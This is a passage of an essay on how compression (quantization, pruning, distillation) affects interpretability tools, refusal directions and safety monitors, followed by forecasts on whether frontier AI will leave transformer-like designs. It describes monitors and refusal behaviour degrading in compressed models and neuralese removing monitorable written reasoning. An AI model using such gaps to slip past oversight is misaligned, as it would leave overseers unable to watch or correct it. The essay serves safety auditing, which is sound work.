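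| Bits | Average weight error, Gemma-2-2B | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Few features survive at 4 bits, yet probes on NF4 models lose almost nothing. This is partly because Duan used plain rounding with one scale per output channel, which is cruder than NF4, GPTQ or AWQ. The survival test is also strict. If independent noise has $s$ times the spread of a feature's own activations, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, which falls below the 0.9 cutoff once $s$ reaches about 0.48. A probe can tolerate that much noise if its two classes are far apart.

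Weak features fail first, as expected from the noise calculation. At 6 bits, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% of those in the bottom quarter. A feature for a rare, strong signal is therefore more likely to survive than average, but an auditor who relies on a weak feature should check it individually.

Duan's main conclusion is that perplexity can fail to reflect this damage, since Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits while 19% of its features blurred. However, that improvement is weak evidence. The unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 459, or 46 with longer contexts, and both are suspiciously high for this model, so the test set-up may have been at fault. Pythia's results support a milder version of the claim, because at 7 bits its perplexity rose by only 2.3% while 14% of its features blurred.

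### Pruning

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a more careful method, scores each weight by

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ holds the values of input $j$ over some sample text, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A small weight on a large input can therefore stay.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared refusal directions in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after compression. The original and compressed models' directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 after quantization, but only 0.34 to 0.90 after half the weights were pruned. A single direction still controlled refusal in every pruned model, so the method and the basic finding transferred.

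The low similarities probably exaggerate how far the direction moved. For each model, Chhabra and Khalili selected the direction that worked best across all layers and several token positions. In four of the five pruned models, the best direction came from a different layer or position than the original direction. In the fifth, the layer and position were the same, and the similarity was 0.90. They also strengthened the original direction in the weights of one layer of each pruned model, which lowered the success rate of most attacks. The original direction therefore still seems to have some effect, though a random direction would be a useful control.

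In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied public SAEs for two Gemma models to pruned versions of those models. The table compares the share of variance the SAE failed to reconstruct with how well the model still predicted text.

| Model | Pruning | Variance missed by the SAE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 1.1% | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% of weights | 1.6% | 822 |
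| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 2.4% | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 26.7% | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 28.3% | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 37.3% | 904 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable after pruning up to half of a model's weights with Wanda. But the pruned Gemma 3 had a perplexity of 34,020, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a random choice among 34,020 equally likely tokens. Good reconstruction of such a broken model's activations is little evidence that the SAE's features still mean anything. Reconstruction was already a lenient test between training runs of Pythia, and it is even less informative here.

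They also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and looked for each of the original model's features in the new SAEs. Rarely active features were more likely to have a match. In Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth of the original features had one, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. If the two SAEs started from the same random weights, rare features might match partly because training had hardly changed them. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Duan did not retrain the SAE and also found that frequent features were more vulnerable. In Duan's tests, pruning 16–18% of the weights damaged mostly the same features as rounding to 6 bits.

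Removing whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model would also remove any probe site, label or circuit component tied to them. Tools on the residual stream would still run, but they would need retesting because the router would send the removed experts' tokens to other experts.

### Distillation produces a new network

A student usually learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, $p_T$, by minimising a loss such as

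$$\mathcal L = \sum_k p_T(k)\,\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)},$$

where $p_S$ are its own. This loss depends only on outputs, so it gives the student no reason to adopt the teacher's coordinates. A student with fewer layers also can't copy a circuit that needs more steps in sequence than it has layers.

Whether tools transfer directly from a teacher model to its distilled student depends on the student's starting weights and width. The developers of the image generator SDXL Turbo started from the weights of its teacher, SDXL, which may be why sparse autoencoders trained on Turbo could also reconstruct SDXL's activations. When a student starts from random weights or has a different width from its teacher, researchers need a map between the two models' activations or new tools.

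Simple maps can recover at least some directions. Armstrong and colleagues mapped a refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one, where it worked fully. Meta trained its 1-billion-parameter Llama partly on the outputs of larger Llamas, so the pair resembles a student and teacher. But similar maps worked between unrelated families, so distillation may not have helped. The result also covers only one direction, so it is weak evidence about whether the two models share circuits or most of their features.

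Refitting tools on distilled models is less of a problem. Google trained Gemma 2 2B by distillation, and it is one of the models researchers have studied most with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Student models can also inherit traits that aren't visible in their training data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) tested how quantization affects a preference acquired this way. It compared precisions from 8 bits down to 2, and 4 bits was the only one at which the preference shifted while the model stayed fluent. An audit of the 16-bit student could therefore miss a shift in the deployed 4-bit model.

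### Checking a monitor on the served model

Good output quality from a compressed model is not enough to approve a monitor for it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and quantization and found that those that kept their quality did not reliably stay safe on tests of refusal, truthfulness, bias and jailbreaks.

A direct way to check a monitor is to run the same saved texts through the full model and the deployed version, keeping the monitor's old threshold. The texts should include attacks, harmless requests and borderline cases, at realistic lengths. The test should count missed attacks, false alarms and changed verdicts. In Khatri's tests at token 20, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points even though 2.76% of verdicts flipped, because new errors and new correct answers largely cancelled out.

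Sample size matters when alarms are rare. If a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, a sample of 1,000 yields about one false alarm, which is too few to tell whether the rate has doubled. A sample of 10,000 yields about 10, so a rise to 20 would be noticeable.

Tests on saved texts do not cover cases where the served model writes something different. Helcig and colleagues measure how closely two models' next-token choices can agree by summing the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible token, $\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$. If the original gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, and the quantized model gives 60% and 40%, the overlap is 90%. Even with 99% agreement at every token, about 18% of 20-token answers would differ somewhere, since $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. A monitor that reads generated text therefore also needs testing on newly labeled answers from the served model.

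If the monitor fails but still ranks texts well, a new threshold may be enough. Otherwise, mapping the served model's activations back to the original's could restore the monitor without new labels. Duan tried this on 111 probe tests that needed repair after fine-tuning, and all of them met the repair standard. That standard was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half the lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. A safety team should therefore set its own limits for missed attacks and false alarms, and test the repaired monitor on texts not used to fit the map.

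Steering vectors and circuits also need causal checks on the deployed model. A steering vector should still steer better than random directions of the same length, and patching a circuit's components should still change the behaviour as it did in the full model. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a protocol that uses the Jacobian lens to find which layers of an 8-bit or 4-bit model represent danger differently from the original. This could help researchers decide where to run those checks.

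## How likely frontier AI is to leave transformer-like designs first

Researchers can adapt most of these tools to a new design, but that takes time, and some forecasters now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers within about a year. If frontier models keep roughly their present design until then, most of today's methods for interpreting and steering them should still apply. How likely they are to keep it depends a good deal on how much a design has to change before it counts as new.

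### Three meanings of "transformer-like"

A model is transformer-like in the broad sense if its layers add to a running vector for each token. A narrower sense also requires that attention move most of the information between tokens. The strict sense also requires that the model output each token after a single pass through layers that each have their own weights.

| Design | Broad sense | Mostly attention | Strict sense |
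|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes, with four vectors per token | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5, three recurrent layers per attention layer | Yes | Only if linear attention counts | Only if linear attention counts |
| Mamba, RWKV | Yes | No | No |
| Ouro, Huginn (looped) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coconut (feeds hidden states back in) | Yes | Yes | No |

Probes, SAEs and steering vectors mostly need only the broad sense, while the analysis of attention heads needs the narrower one.

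The middle definition is the hardest to apply. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, a play-money betting market on the design of the first AI with general human-level ability, uses a version of it. Under the market's rules, models with linear attention count as transformers, but Mamba and RWKV do not. Yet Mamba-2's update is linear attention with a decay factor, so the market could resolve differently for two models with nearly the same equations. The broad definition is also awkward in some cases, since it would exclude an otherwise ordinary model whose blocks choose among the outputs of all earlier blocks, because that model has no running vector.

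### What open-weight models use at the end of 2026

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka remarks on how structurally similar GPT-2, from 2019, still is to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. Developers have replaced nearly every part since then, but mostly one at a time and within the same stack of layers.

The most widespread change has been to the feed-forward block, which many models now split into experts, running only a few for each token. Mistral Large 4, released in November 2026, has 1 trillion parameters but uses about 52 billion per token, running four of its 128 experts plus a shared one (Gölge, 2026, *Machine Learns*). *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) extends the idea to attention by giving the value projections their own experts. One K2-Horizon model nearly matches a dense 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, with a seventh of the active parameters.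 Because of that saving, developers are unlikely to return to dense models, except where convenience matters more. Google offers Gemma 4 as both a mixture of experts and a 31-billion-parameter dense model, partly because the dense one is easier to fine-tune.

Most changes to attention are meant to save memory. In the spring 2026 releases that Raschka surveys in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, developers mainly wanted to shrink the store of keys and values, which grows large when agents work through long texts. In the smallest Gemma 4, only the first 15 of 35 layers compute their own keys and values, and the other 20 reuse them. Laguna XS.2, a coding model, limits attention in 30 of its 40 layers to the last 512 tokens. The hybrids from Qwen, Kimi and Nvidia replace many attention layers with recurrent ones, again largely to save memory. Saving memory gives developers little reason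 to change the residual stream, which takes up little memory by comparison.

Successful changes spread quickly. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* recounts that Kimi K2's developers started from DeepSeek's architecture and that GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. DeepSeek published its constrained version of split residual streams on 31 December 2025, after testing it on models of up to 27 billion parameters. By the following May, it was in the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A change that leaves the rest of the stack unchanged can therefore reach a flagship model within five months of publication, which is less time than researchers have usually needed to adapt a full set of tools.

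Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open preview of the design planned for Qwen4, shows where model designs are heading. It gates its residual branches, selects small blocks of text for attention, and puts 51 billion of its 125 billion parameters into a lookup table for short character fragments (Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*). Such tables run efficiently on chips with little memory, and Constantin connects that choice to the export controls that keep the best chips from Chinese companies. For interpretability, the table is another component that writes to the residual stream.

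Developers also sometimes reverse such changes. MiniMax, for example, used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model in 2025, then returned to full attention in M2 a few months later. Its engineers said that linear attention had looked fine on standard tests but fell behind on multi-step reasoning at larger scale, and that the supporting software was immature. M2.5 kept plain grouped-query attention in February 2026, which stood out among the ten designs in Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). MiniMax has since published a sparse attention method. The reasoning weakness appeared only in large models, which is a reason to discount small-scale results for any proposed successor to the transformer.

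Designs that depart further from the transformer remain small. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 102 models, including xLSTM, a recurrent network with 7 billion parameters, and Ouro, a looped model with 2.6 billion. The largest model listed, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion.

### What closed models use

The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their designs secret. OpenAI called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style" model in 2023 but withheld its size and other architectural details. Google described Gemini 2.5 in 2025 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads a residual stream in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that model is transformer-like at least in the broad sense. All these models are several generations old.

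The performance of open-weight models gives indirect evidence about whether closed models use a different architecture. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. If familiar designs can match a closed model's score three months later, that score did not require a secret architecture. This evidence is weak, though, because more computation or better data could make up for a worse design. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, also measured a wider gap in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 points and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

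Outsiders might not learn of a new architecture promptly, because it is the kind of information a company would keep back. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

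### Wagers, forecasts and dissenters

The best-known bet on the question ends in less than four weeks. Jonathan Frankle bet fellow machine-learning researcher Sasha Rush that a "Transformer-like model" would still lead on most natural language processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. According to a bettor on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which mirrors the wager, Rush counts a mixture of experts as Transformer-like if the experts are transformers. The terms leave much open to interpretation, since that bettor asked about mixtures of experts and another asked about hybrids.

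The Manifold market has stood at 64%, which probably includes doubt about the definition. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) reached 98%, with only 19 forecasters. Earlier Metaculus forecasts were 72% from 13 forecasters and 90% from 16.

Frankle looks almost certain to win his bet if hybrids count as transformer-like. Bettors' reasons are more useful for predicting what happens after that bet ends. One abandoned a bet against transformers because researchers seemed to be turning from new architectures to better reinforcement learning. Another, on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, doubted that a lab would risk a very large training run on an untried design. DeepSeek has since taken such a risk with split residual streams, which weakens the second reason.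 But DeepSeek was modifying an existing design and had a known fallback, which a wholly new design would lack.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, has the leading company change its models' architecture in March 2027. The models start to think in "neuralese", which means passing internal vectors back into the model instead of writing down every thought as text. The change is attractive because these vectors can carry more information than tokens. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A residual stream with 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each has room for 131,072 bits, although much of that would be redundant.

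Training is the main obstacle to neuralese, because each step needs the vector produced by the previous one. A model learning from ordinary text can process every position in a document at once, since the whole text is already available. Coconut and the looped models already do something similar to neuralese on a small scale. A neuralese model would fail the strict definition but meet the other two, so researchers could still fit probes and steering vectors to it. They would lose the written reasoning, which is the easiest part to monitor.

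Some prominent researchers expect a larger change. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that predicting one token at a time lets errors accumulate and that text teaches a model too little about the physical world. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains a network to predict an internal representation of the missing part of an image or video. JEPA mainly changes how a network is trained, and its image version, I-JEPA, uses a standard vision transformer. If LeCun is right, probes and SAEs could still work, but lenses would no longer have a vocabulary to decode into.

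OpenAI's Sam Altman has bet that someone will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced (Dubach, *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*). The shift from LSTMs shows that such gains are possible, but Altman's bet has no date, and what matters here is whether the next gain comes before or after transformative AI.

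### How short timelines change the odds

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts on 10 November 2026. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

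Their main evidence was METR's study, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

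These forecasts are volatile. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. As recently as August, under even their most aggressive model, the acceleration they now infer had less than a 4% chance. So it makes sense to consider long timelines as well as short ones.

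If the chance of an architectural shift is $p$ each year, the chance of one within $t$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^t.$$

With $p = 10\%$, that gives 15% over 18 months and 65% over ten years. The date of transformative AI is itself uncertain, so a better calculation treats the two events as a race. Suppose each has a constant rate, and transformative AI has a median arrival time of $m$ years. Then

$$P(\text{shift first}) = \frac{h}{h + (\ln 2)/m}, \qquad h = -\ln(1-p).$$

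For $p = 10\%$, the chance that frontier AI leaves transformer-like designs before transformative AI arrives is 19% if the median time to transformative AI is 18 months, and 60% if it is ten years. Someone who expects transformative AI soon therefore has much less reason to worry about a reset than someone who expects it in the late 2030s.

The 10% is only an illustration, but it does not seem absurd given how long transformers have lasted. By a crude rule, something that has lasted $T$ years has a $t/(T+t)$ chance of ending in the next $t$ years. Transformers appeared about nine and a half years ago, so the rule gives them a 14% chance of ending within 18 months and a 51% chance within ten years. Residual networks are two years older, so their chances are slightly lower. The rule ignores everything else we know, including how little the replacements of the past two years have changed the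 stack.

### What could break the link

The calculation assumes that architecture research continues at its usual pace, while the short timelines assume that AI speeds up research. These assumptions conflict unless AI speeds up other research but not work on architectures. If architecture research moves at twice its historical pace, 18 months will bring three years' worth of progress, making a shift more likely than the calculation suggests.

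| Yearly chance at the historical pace | 18 months | 18 months at double pace | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 15% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 41% | 66% | 97% |

If progress ran at ten times the historical pace, a 10% yearly chance of leaving transformer-like designs would become a 79% chance over 18 months. Short timelines therefore offer less protection against a change of architecture than their length in months implies, and the more progress accelerates, the less protection they offer.

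However, AI may not speed up all kinds of research equally. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, reports rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. But models are still weaker at judgment than at coding, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Such models would be better at tuning an existing architecture than at choosing a new direction. Architecture search suits them in that training loss gives it a measurable target, but MiniMax's experience suggests that loss and standard tests can miss problems at scale. Checking for those problems takes large training runs, which use scarce computation no matter how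 fast the coding is.

The change could also come during a takeoff. A superhuman AI researcher could be an ordinary transformer and then design a successor that is not. Today's tools would then apply to the researcher but perhaps not to its successor. The researcher could adapt the tools to the successor, if its developers told it to and had reason to trust the result.

Existing hardware and software favour small changes. Graphics chips are fastest at large matrix multiplications, so a design that must process tokens one at a time starts at a disadvantage. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet avoid this with updates written to handle many tokens at once during training. Hao and colleagues point out that current serving engines build their interfaces around particular ways of storing keys and values, and two of the systems they compared could not run a model with latent attention. Their own engine runs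 that model and a hybrid, so serving software delays new designs more than it prevents them. As AI does more of the coding, the delay should get shorter.

The argument for keeping reasoning in visible text applies mainly to neuralese and looping. In 2025, researchers from several leading laboratories warned that written reasoning gives developers a valuable but fragile way to monitor models, and asked developers to consider the risk of losing it when choosing architectures. In the slower of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the company returns to models that think in English so that it can monitor their reasoning. The researchers' warning isn't binding, and a company that found neuralese made its models much more capable would have a strong incentive to use it, especially if it believed a rival already did.

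The chance that a leading model stops being transformer-like in the broad sense before the end of 2027 seems to be roughly 5–10%. Nearly every current alternative keeps the running vector, and developers would need to show that a replacement works at full scale within a year. The chance is considerably higher for the strict sense, perhaps one in four, because looping and neuralese need no new kind of layer and small models already use both. A leading model could leave the middle category at any time by adopting linear attention, depending on whose definition is used, and a closed model may already have done so.
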